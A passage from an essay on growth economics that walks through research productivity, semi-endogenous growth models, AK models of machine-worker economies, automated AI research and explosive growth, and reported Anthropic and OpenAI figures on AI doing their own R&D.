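They therefore estimated how wages changed with the size of the workforce, and looked for wage increases that population could not explain. They found none before 1600. When the population recovered, wages fell back roughly in line with the earlier pattern. From about 1600, wages were higher than that pattern implied, so workers must have become more productive.

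| Period | Growth per decade, 2021 working paper | Growth per decade, published version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | none | none |
| 1600 to about 1800 | 4% | 2% |
| From about 1810 | 18% | 5% |

The estimated growth rates fell sharply between the two versions, but the starting date stayed the same. In the published version, much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution comes from land becoming less important to production, as in Hansen and Prescott's model.

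A start date of 1600 is too early for much of Mokyr's explanation. Bacon published his best-known book on scientific method in 1620, the Royal Society dates from the 1660s, and most provincial societies were founded in the eighteenth century, so none of these can have started the growth. Printing and the freer exchange of ideas that Mokyr traces back to 1450 came early enough, but they existed across much of Europe and do not explain why English productivity began to rise when it did.

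The early growth was also very slow, at 2% a decade, which raises productivity by only about half in 200 years. Mokyr's account fits the later period better, when growth sped up and did not fade. The evidence is from one country and depends on old wage records, which historians dispute, but it suggests that organised knowledge strengthened growth that was already under way.

### From learned societies to laboratories

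Members of learned societies mostly paid for their own research or relied on patrons. In the later nineteenth century, companies began to hire scientists to make discoveries for them. The dye industry is the clearest example. In 1856 William Perkin, an 18-year-old chemistry student in London, accidentally made a purple dye while trying to produce quinine. German companies later employed teams of university-trained chemists to search for dyes systematically. One of these companies, BASF, began selling synthetic indigo in 1897, 17 years after Adolf von Baeyer first made it in a laboratory.

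A company laboratory could make a scientific discovery usable in industry, as BASF's did with ammonia, which farmers need for fertiliser. In 1909 Fritz Haber demonstrated that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia under high pressure, but his best catalysts were too rare or too difficult to use in a factory. BASF's chemists knew from his work what kind of substance to look for, and the company had enough staff to test roughly 2,500 substances. They found a cheap catalyst based on iron.

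In the United States, Thomas Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park in 1876, General Electric founded a research laboratory in 1900, and researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. By then, a company could decide how much research to do much as it decided how many machines to buy, so the number of researchers no longer depended on how many people happened to be curious and could afford to experiment.

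### What the number of journals can show

By Derek de Solla Price's count, the number of scientific journals had been doubling every 15 years since 1750, long before the world economy grew that fast. Hanson saw this as a clue to what made industry different, and suggested that published papers might be close to the basic unit of growth in the industrial mode.

Price put the number of journals at about ten in 1750 and 10,000 by 1900. That thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, or one every 15 years. If research was the new sector inside the old economy, we would expect it to grow rapidly like this while it was still tiny, long before the economy as a whole sped up.

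But Price counted every journal ever founded, including those that had closed. Michael Mabe (2003) counted only active scholarly journals and found that their number had grown by about 3.5% a year since 1800, doubling every 20 years. Hanson also reports that the number of journals doubled only every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, which would mean that science sped up just before industry did. However, the first two scientific journals appeared in 1665, so that estimate depends on about ten titles.

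Another problem is that most of the early papers had little to do with factories. In an index of scientific papers from 1665 to 1800 that Mokyr cites, 19% were about astronomy and 18% about zoology, but only 6% were about chemistry and 4% about mechanics.

Even a perfect match would not show that journals caused growth. Price thought that technology had influenced science more than the reverse, and richer countries can afford more scientists. Once a society spends a fairly constant share of its income on research, research spending must also grow as fast as the economy, whichever causes the other. The journal counts are good evidence that organised science was expanding rapidly long before the world economy was, but the fact that both figures are near 15 years adds almost nothing.

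### Why steady growth takes more researchers

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which growth comes from paid research. He assumed, partly to keep the mathematics simple, that a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by a fixed percentage every year. Five times as many researchers should then produce five times as much growth. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, without any comparable increase in growth.

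Jones's alternative is semi-endogenous growth, in which φ, the effect of existing knowledge on the search for more, is below 1. Knowledge then grows in the long run at λn / (1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of research effort and λ measures how much extra researchers help. Growth is "endogenous" because it comes from people's decisions to do research, but only "semi" because those decisions can't change its long-run rate unless they permanently raise n.

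If λ is 1, φ is −2 and research effort grows by 4.5% a year, the formula gives 4.5% / 3, so knowledge grows by 1.5% a year and doubles every 46 years. Each time knowledge doubles, the same percentage growth requires eight times as much research effort. Research effort doubles about every 15 years, so it grows eightfold in those 46 years and the growth rate of knowledge stays constant.

If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would slow immediately. After t years it would be 1.5% / (1 + 0.045t).

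| Years after research effort stops growing | Growth of knowledge per year | Knowledge, compared with the start | Knowledge if research effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 0.75% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 | 0.46% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 0.27% | 1.8 times | 4.5 times |

In the equation, the easier access to knowledge that Mokyr describes makes each researcher more productive, which raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. With φ at −2, making every researcher ten times as productive would eventually only about double the level of technology. φ may have been higher in the eighteenth century, when researchers had less to learn before they could contribute. Mokyr suggests that the feedback between science and technology may be strong enough for knowledge to grow without limit. A fixed number of researchers could sustain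 even exponential growth only if φ were at least 1, and Jones's figures are strong evidence that it is lower.

### How fast research productivity has fallen

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) estimated research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by that effort. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or by half about every 13 years. Together these figures imply that productivity growth fell by nearly half.

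"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports a similar decline in research productivity for computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but by 2014 doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Each chip researcher now adds far more transistors than in the past. Twenty doublings make a chip's transistor count about a million times larger, so the number added each year is also about a million times larger. Divided among 18 times as many researchers, that is more than 50,000 times as many transistors each. Bloom and colleagues still find that research productivity has fallen, because they measure output as a percentage increase, and sustaining exponential growth of 35% a year now takes 18 times as many researchers.

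Estimates of φ are very different for Moore's law and for the whole economy. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, which gives a φ of about 0.8 if λ is 1. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of about −2. A technology that improves as fast as chips did can therefore be a poor guide to research in general.

Mokyr argues that science keeps creating tools that put harder discoveries within reach, and he objects to the common explanation that researchers have already made the easy ones. For example, X-ray crystallography, a method of working out how atoms are arranged, has contributed to more than 20 Nobel prizes. Such tools are a good reason to expect discoveries to continue. But researchers in the twentieth century already had better microscopes, computers and lasers, and it still took 23 times as much research to produce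 less growth. To reverse the trend, new instruments would have to help much more than earlier ones did.

Mokyr also mentions an argument that companies run out of ideas, but new companies replace them. This could explain why research becomes less productive within ageing companies, but not why it has become less productive across the American economy, which includes the new companies.

Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked patents to American companies over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. The connection between patents and company growth was fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patents had declined. If they are right, part of what Bloom and colleagues blame on research has other causes, such as weaker competition or slower adoption of new methods. But patents are an imperfect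 measure of ideas, because companies can file more of them for legal reasons. The quality of researchers may also have changed. If the most talented people were already doing research in the 1930s, later recruits would be less productive on average even if ideas were no harder to find.

These objections make it uncertain why research productivity fell and by how much. Romer's original prediction still fails, because research effort has grown enormously and the growth rate hasn't risen with it.

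### How long the number of researchers can keep rising

Jones's model explains steady growth more easily under industry than under farming. Growth under farming could stay steady only if λ and φ happened to balance, whereas industrial growth can stay steady with any φ below 1, as long as research effort grows at a steady rate.

That condition can't hold forever. A 23-fold increase over about 80 years is growth of nearly 4% a year, while the American population grew by little more than 1% a year. If researchers began as 1% of all workers and their number kept growing three percentage points faster than the workforce, every worker would be a researcher in about 150 years.

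In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones estimated that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American income per person. Most of the rest came from changes that must eventually end, such as longer education and a larger share of people doing research. China and India may provide many more researchers for decades, but world population growth is slowing.

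Hanson assumes that a growth mode keeps its pace until a faster one overtakes it. If Jones is right, industrial growth will slow by itself once the number of researchers stops growing quickly, unless machines can take over much of the research.

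## How fast could an economy of machine workers grow?

In standard growth models, an economy of machine workers could grow at anywhere from about 5% a year to a doubling every month or two. Growth could be very fast because workers are the one major input that nobody can produce quickly, and machines that did all the work would remove that limit. The rate depends mainly on how many tasks would still need people and how quickly machines could reproduce themselves and everything they use.

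### When an economy can build its workers

A factory owner who buys a second set of machines usually has to hire more people to double output. Suppliers can build the machines in weeks or months, but a new worker takes about 20 years to grow up and learn a trade. If machines multiply faster than workers, some machines stand idle, and each extra one adds less output than the one before. Hanson concludes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that today's economy therefore has to grow mainly through innovation.

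Now suppose that machines can do every job. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, because there is no shortage of workers to hold them back. Every input has become accumulable, which means that people can increase it by reinvesting output. Economists call this an AK model, after its equation:

Y = AK

- Y is output per year.
- K is the stock of capital, including the machines that have replaced workers.
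- A is how much output each unit of capital produces in a year. (In the idea production function, A stood for knowledge.)

If people invest a share s of output, they add sAK to the capital stock each year. If a share d of the stock wears out, they lose dK. Dividing the difference by K gives:

growth = sA − d

The size of the economy doesn't appear in this formula, so the growth rate is the same however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If better designs keep raising A, growth speeds up.

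Hanson says that factories can usually double their capital in a few weeks to a few months. Suppose it takes one month when all output goes into new capital. Then A is 0.69 × 12, or about 8.3. If people invest only a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.25 × 8.3 − 0.05, or about 2.03 a year. The economy doubles every 0.69 / 2.03 years, or about four months.

| Time for capital to double if all output is invested | A | Economy's doubling time, half of output invested | Economy's doubling time, a quarter invested |
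|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 12 | 1.4 months | 2.8 months |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 6 months | 13 months |
| 20 months (roughly the United States today) | 0.41 | 4.4 years | 13 years |

The last row uses the whole American economy, which produces about $29 trillion a year. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts its capital stock at about $70 trillion. An AK economy with this ratio of output to capital (A) would grow by only about 5% a year if it invested a quarter of its output.

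The American economy is so much slower than Hanson's factories partly because a factory buys steel, chips and electricity from other firms. Each month a factory may ship equipment worth as much as its own, but part of that value comes from its suppliers, whose mines and power stations take years to build. Hanson's estimate of a few weeks is therefore probably too short for a complete supply chain. The American figure is probably too long for an economy of machine workers, since it includes houses and roads, and many machines now stop when their operators go home.

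Hanson thinks such an economy could plausibly double every month or so. To grow that fast while people invested half of output, the whole supply chain would have to be able to double in about two weeks. A doubling time of a few months to a few years seems easier to defend, still much faster than today's 20 years or so.

Erdil and Besiroglu treat AI workers separately from other capital. They price an AI worker at about $15,000, the cost of enough computing to match an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year, requires people to invest about 20% of output, which is normal for a Western country.

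By the same formula, they would have to invest 46% of what they produced if an AI worker cost $50,000, and all of it if one cost $150,000. The cost would reach $150,000 if the brain performs ten times more operations than assumed. The $15,000 figure covers chips and electricity but not a robot body, so it suits an accountant better than a plumber. On the other hand, the calculation makes the pessimistic assumption that neither hardware nor general technology ever improves.

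### Computers that first help and then compete

In a 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson modelled the change from human to machine labour. A machine substitutes for people in the jobs it can do and complements them in other jobs, because doing one job better makes the rest more valuable. For example, route-planning software lets a lorry driver deliver more, but software that drives the lorry competes with the driver.

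At first, while computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs that suit them best, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, wages fall along with the price of computers, possibly below what a person needs to live. People could still become richer if they owned enough of the computers.

In this model, a doubling of all inputs less than doubles output. Hanson chose this assumption, along with others, to keep his estimates conservative. Each input has a weight, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Ordinary capital has a weight of 0.5, human labour 0.25 and computers 0.02. General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices fall by about 35%, which halves them every two years. The growth rate is then:

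(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

When machines replace workers, the weight of human labour moves to computers, which now have 0.27:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If people keep a weight of 0.05, for instance because customers want a human to serve them, the doubling time is 27 months.

Nearly all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the second calculation would give growth of 1% / 0.23 = 4.3%, the same as before machines replaced anyone. If prices halved every four years, growth would be about 25%. In the AK argument, by contrast, growth is fast even if machines never get cheaper.

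The change from human to machine labour could be quick. In a version of his model with many types of job, Hanson supposes that people's advantage over computers is three times larger in a job at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. If output per person also grew by 22% a year, machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. Hanson's historical curves gave around 2025 as the median date for the economy to begin doubling every one to two years. In 2026 the world economy is growing at about 3% a year, so that forecast failed.

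The paper mentions brain emulations, which it calls "uploads", as one route to machine labour. In his later book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy run by emulations and expects it to double every month or so. Copying an emulation would avoid the slowest step in producing a skilled worker, which is training. A company that had trained one emulated engineer could copy her whenever it had a spare computer, and each copy would start with all her experience. The number of workers could then grow as fast as factories built computers.

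Any other machine that did the same work as an emulation at the same cost would have the same effect on growth. The monthly doubling still depends on how quickly the whole supply chain could expand, so the objection about mines and power stations applies to emulation too.

Growth this fast also could not last long. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Energy use could therefore double about 12 times before it matched the supply of sunlight. If energy use grew as fast as output and output doubled every month, an economy on Earth would reach that limit in about a year. Hanson expects the next mode to last only a year or so before something else changes.

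### Machines as researchers

Machines could also do the research that improves other machines. In Jones's model, the effect depends on r = λ / (1 − φ), the percentage by which knowledge eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy imply that r is about one-third.

Suppose machines do all the research but producing goods still takes people. If knowledge rises by 1%, output rises by about 1% and pays for 1% more machine researchers. They eventually raise knowledge by another r%, which pays for more researchers, and so on. If r is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. If r is one-third, the rounds add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ... = 1.5, so long-run growth would be only 50% faster than before. With the population growing at 1% a year, productivity growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5%.

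The economy could still boom before growth settled at that rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months, and another five years at that pace would multiply it by 64.

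Automating production makes explosive growth much easier to reach. If α is the combined weight of all the inputs that people can accumulate, growth explodes when r is greater than 1 − α. Capital has a weight of about one-third today, so r would have to be more than two-thirds. If machines did all the work and natural resources kept a weight of 5%, α would be 0.95 and r would only have to exceed 0.05. Even Bloom and colleagues' low estimate is well above that. This is a good reason to think that automating production matters at least as much for growth as automating research.

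Estimates of r are also much higher for the technologies that AI runs on. Trammell and Korinek put r at about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when progress in each of several such fields speeds up progress in the others.

Suppose, for simplicity, that r is 0.6 for both software and chips. If machines do only the software research, 10% more virtual researchers eventually make software 6% better. That allows 6% more virtual researchers, and the effect fades. If machines also do the chip research, the same 10% makes chips 6% better too. Together, the two improvements allow about 12% more virtual researchers, more than the original 10%, so growth explodes.

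Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop, and they add an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, explosive growth requires the combined strength of the two loops to be greater than the diminishing returns to research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

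The 5% figure suggests that robots would not have to take over most of the economy first. But the simulation starts with fully automated software research, so the six years do not include the time needed to automate it. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks prevent the explosion unless machines take over tasks fast enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring such a condition, with the economic loop included, among the work still to be done.

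Researchers also need computing power and data to train and test AI systems, and a shortage of either could slow software progress, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Learning from real use may also be hard to speed up. Trammell and Korinek suggest that even a large number of AI researchers as capable as Einstein might eventually run short of information that only a larger economy could generate.

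Another problem is that most models assume research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator, would let more engineers work at once.

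What happens then depends on how fast those tools improve:

- If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, machine researchers may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

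Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he considers the evidence incomplete because researchers have hardly studied how fast automated research tools improve. Forecasts also depend on the choice of growth model. He notes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that people who forecast AI's effects have almost always used models like Jones's, although growth theorists have another main family. In some models from that second family, the growth rate has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise.

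### Weak links

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI may well speed up growth but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. Someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can solve huge systems of equations instantly, but people still have to decide which problems are worth solving.

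To see how strong this effect is, imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks and one worker on each. If x₁ is the amount of the first task that gets done, x₂ the amount of the second, and so on, output is:

100 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀₀)

This is a CES combination with an elasticity of substitution of one half, so more of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another. At first every x is 1, and output is 100/100, or 1. Suppose machines make 50 of the tasks nearly free, so people can have as much of them as they like. Those 50 terms fall to almost zero, and output becomes 100/50, or 2. If the 50 workers who lost their jobs move to the other tasks, each of these has two workers, and output becomes 100/25, or 4.

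| Share of tasks that become nearly free | Output if displaced workers can't move | Output if they move and work equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The first row is close to an example from Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti. According to Balsinde (2026), who summarised a talk about their work, infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise American GDP by only about 2%.

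Automation still matters when weak links limit its effect. A fourfold increase spread over 20 years would add about 7 percentage points to growth each year. If half of the remaining tasks then became nearly free every 20 years, growth would stay that high. Trammell and Korinek show more generally that output grows exponentially if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth therefore depends more on how fast machines take over tasks than on the share they can do at any one time.

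Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used American data to estimate what automation has contributed so far. Within individual tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from that paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

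In a faster scenario, where machines improve at the pace of computer chips in every task, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's critique, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that figure, but the blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner. Even Jones and Tonetti's model predicts explosive growth once machines can do every task, so the two sides disagree mostly about when that will happen.

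Two centuries of automation without explosive growth support Jones's view. But past machines usually did one kind of work, so engineers had to automate each task separately. If a machine could learn any job as well as a person can, it could take over many tasks at once, including new ones, and past rates of automation would be a poor guide to future rates.

Some tasks might last for other reasons, since people may go on wanting human carers, athletes and priests even if machines could replace them. Rising wages, however, would encourage automation. If a robot costs $200,000 a year and replaces a worker who earns $60,000, nobody would buy it now. But if wages rise by 2% a year and the robot's price stays the same, it becomes worthwhile in about 60 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, even if machines never get cheaper, as long as someone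 can build machines that do all the work.

### How finely balanced are the models?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a direct reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Its main objection is that an AK model produces steady exponential growth only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly below 1, each new machine adds a little less than the last, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves. If it is slightly above 1, output reaches infinity in a finite time.

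This matters a great deal over an unlimited future but much less over the first ten doublings, in which capital grows about 1,000-fold. Over that period, the growth rate from investment falls by only about 30% if the exponent is 0.95 and rises by about 40% if it is 1.05. In either case, an economy that began by doubling every year would still be doubling in less than two years at the end. Only an exponent well below 1 would prevent a large change. At 0.8, for example, the growth rate would fall by three-quarters.

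Other models are sensitive to small changes in their parameters. In one version of his 2001 model, Hanson let technology improve with experience. Moving the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth became impossible and the economy accelerated without limit. Nobody can measure such a weight to within one percentage point, so that version can't produce a useful forecast.

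The share of income that goes to natural resources has a similar effect. If technology improves by 1% a year and machines do all the work, long-run growth is 1% divided by that share. The economy would grow 10% a year with a share of 10%, 20% with a share of 5%, and 50% with a share of 2%. Trammell and Korinek note that resources now earn less than 5% of income, but their share could rise if machines multiplied faster than people could find new supplies.

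FAI also predicts that limited demand will hold growth back, as it does in most fast-growing sectors. Once people have enough pizza, a pizzeria's better methods don't help anyone make hamburgers. This is a fair reason not to apply one firm's growth rate to the whole economy, but it is less convincing for machines that could do any job, since their owners could switch them to making hamburgers or building more machines. FAI predicts that AI will speed up growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, but describes lasting growth of 30% a year as hard to imagine.

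Erdil and Besiroglu examined three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They consider many of the objections weak because they lack numbers. For example, saying that land or energy will limit growth doesn't establish whether the limit is ten times today's output or ten thousand times. They take regulation more seriously, since governments could restrict the development or use of AI. But they doubt that governments could hold AI back for long, because that would probably require lasting global cooperation while the cost of training AI fell.

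They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against placing much confidence in that estimate. This seems a reasonable reading of the models, most of which give similar results if machines can do everything. The estimate is less useful for the next few decades, when machines may be able to do only part of the work.

### The quantities in dispute

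The most important unknown is how quickly machines will take over the remaining human tasks. While some essential tasks still need people, growth also depends on how well other tasks can substitute for them. The elasticity of one half in the worked case was only an assumption. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, making half of them free would at most double output, even after every displaced worker had moved to the other half.

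If machines could do all the work, the speed of growth would depend mainly on how long a complete supply chain takes to reproduce itself. No supply chain runs without people yet, so the only estimates of that time come from single factories, which give a figure that is too short, and from whole economies, which give one that is probably too long. Economists could narrow this range by tracing what it takes to build a robot, back through the chip factories and power stations to the mines.

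The disputed quantities for machine researchers are r and the number who can usefully work at once. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem for a fixed time. This experiment could show at what group size agents begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

Economic statistics show no sign of explosive growth so far. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek report that growth isn't rising, that capital and labour still complement each other, and that there is little evidence of unusually fast growth in the supply chains for robots and computers. This is fairly good evidence that machines have not begun to replace workers in production on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about research, because AI systems could improve rapidly inside a few laboratories for some time before GDP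 figures changed.

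## Would machine intelligence spread knowledge in a new way?

Developers can copy a trained AI system with all its skills, whereas every person has to learn a skill afresh. Machine intelligence would therefore pass on existing skills in a new way, but it might not spread new discoveries any faster. Hanson raises this doubt about his own emulation scenario in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*. He had expected an emulation economy to grow quickly mainly because workers would be cheap to make, not because innovations would spread better, as he thinks they did in past accelerations. He still believes that today's methods of spreading innovations are far from any fundamental limit, and that better ones could speed up growth another 60-fold.

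### Copying a worker and spreading an innovation

Cheap workers and better transmission of knowledge are harder to separate than Hanson's doubt suggests. Emulated workers are cheap largely because copying a worker also copies its skills. Suppose machines do all the work, their owners reinvest all output, and the stock of machines can double in a month. If each new machine had to spend 20 years learning its trade, as a person does, the stock would take more than three and a half years to double.

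However, copying skilled workers isn't enough to combine their innovations. Suppose two factories start with identical emulated engineers, and one finds a better way to cool a motor while the other finds a better way to wind its coils. Copying either engineer spreads one improvement and leaves out the other. To combine the two, one engineer has to explain her method to the other, who needs about as much practice to learn it as the person she was modelled on would. So Hanson's doubt is reasonable for emulations.

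Developers of trained AI systems can also collect records of what many copies did and train the next version on all of them, so that every new copy knows the improvements that different copies found. If this worked reliably, it would be a new way of spreading innovations in Hanson's sense. It might not, because training could easily miss a useful lesson that appears only once or twice in the records.

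Hanson had discussed a similar idea before he wrote about the fifth meta-innovation. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he thought a large community of AIs that could diversify and communicate might advance more quickly through something like cultural evolution. But he pointed out that computers had long been able to share knowledge easily.

### Three advantages of a trained system

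The first advantage is that skills multiply quickly. If a master trains one apprentice every seven years, and every apprentice becomes a master who does the same, one expert becomes about 1,000 in 70 years. The owner of a trained system can run 1,000 copies as soon as enough chips are available.

One system can also draw on much of the written record. Someone who reads a book a week for 60 years finishes about 3,000 books, and developers train a single model on far more text than that. This lowers what Mokyr calls the access cost of knowledge. A potter whose glazes crack can describe the problem in her own words instead of finding out who knows the answer, though she still has to decide whether to believe the reply.

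The third advantage is that many copies can search for improvements in parallel. In Henrich's model of cumulative culture, however, skills improve only because learners' results vary and a few do better than the expert. Exact copying preserves a skill without improving it, no matter how many copies there are. Developers therefore have to vary the copies' tasks, instructions or training, and then select what works. This is why Hanson's condition that the AIs be able to diversify is important.

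In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) compare AI with writing and printing. Writing stores knowledge and printing copies it cheaply, while AI can also analyse it and produce more. In their equation, the productivity of mental work depends on accessible knowledge, human ability and effort. Writing and printing increase accessible knowledge, while AI makes ability and effort more effective. If all three factors have equal weight and AI makes both ability and effort ten times as effective, productivity rises by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6.

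That would be a very large gain, but it would happen only once, because higher productivity does not lead to more knowledge in the equation. The comparison with writing also weakens the case for faster growth, since writing had no visible effect on the growth rate when it arrived.

The table compares machine intelligence with the three earlier modes. Older methods remain in use in the later modes, and the last column combines what AI systems do now with what they might do in a machine-intelligence economy.

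| | Foraging | Farming | Industry | Machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people store knowledge | Memory and habit | Seed, livestock, lasting tools, some writing | Printed books, journals, designs, machines | Trained models and records of their work |
| How it gets copied | Watching and imitating skilled people | Borrowing seed, apprenticeship, trade | Reading, schooling, hiring experts | Copying a file and running it on more chips |
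| Who searches for improvements | Anyone practising a skill, often by accident | Farmers and craftsmen in the course of their work | Paid researchers and engineers | Researchers using AI agents, and later perhaps mostly the agents |
| What limits the rate | Copying errors and the number of people in contact | Slow contact between places, lost techniques | The number of researchers, and ideas that get harder to find | Chips, experiments, missing data, and people's judgement while it is still needed |

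The row on copying shows the clearest difference from earlier growth modes. In industry, the slow step is educating people to use what is in books. A trained system removes that step for any work it can do well.

### Knowledge that is hard to copy

Much of what people know isn't written down. A welder may judge a joint by the sound and colour of the metal without being able to explain how, and a farmer knows which corner of a field floods in spring. European explorers with plenty of books starved in places where a local teenager could have lived easily. A model trained on text lacks the same kind of knowledge, although video and sensors could record some of what the welder notices.

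Physical experiments also take time, equipment and materials. A million copies of an agronomist could design better wheat trials, and run more of them if they had the land, but they would still have to wait for the wheat to ripen. BASF's chemists needed equipment and materials for every catalyst they tested, so more chemists would have helped only if the company had bought more of both.

People and firms may be slow to use knowledge even when it is available to them. A hospital might learn of a better treatment on the day it is discovered but still need new equipment, trained staff and a regulator's approval before using it.

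Some of these obstacles would shrink as machines did more of the work. If robots did the welding, the best robot's sensor records could help train the others, and a firm could update them all without having to persuade individual welders to change their habits. Other obstacles would remain, such as the time wheat takes to grow.

Hanson's point about computers is a different objection. Anyone could copy a spreadsheet program perfectly in the 1980s, yet growth did not speed up, so easy copying is not enough to speed it up. But a programmer had to understand a task well enough to write out the steps before a computer could do it, which left out most of what skilled people know. Developers can now train systems to do tasks that nobody has fully described. If this affects growth, it will be because far more kinds of skill can be copied.

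In the 2016 conversation, Hanson doubted that a few insights would be enough for this. Open Philanthropy reports that he saw the brain as many different modules, so improving one would do little for the whole. He proposed ordinary software as the benchmark for AI, and an advance there usually helps only one industry. Today's models are much less specialised, since the same model can review literature, write code and fix a broken server.

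### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Any new way of spreading knowledge should show up early in AI research, because researchers there do nearly all of their work on computers. Two leading AI companies published figures about their own research in September 2026.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced an R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and was fully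 autonomous in none of it. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up progress. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. But when some steps speed up, the slower ones limit the overall pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Human review of that code then became the new constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

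OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output.

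OpenAI also gives some evidence about how knowledge spreads inside the company. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at solving these problems, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts to a main technical support channel also fell, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. People usually get this kind of local know-how by asking a colleague, so the change is a small but direct example of AI spreading knowledge in a new way, though it doesn't show that new discoveries spread faster.

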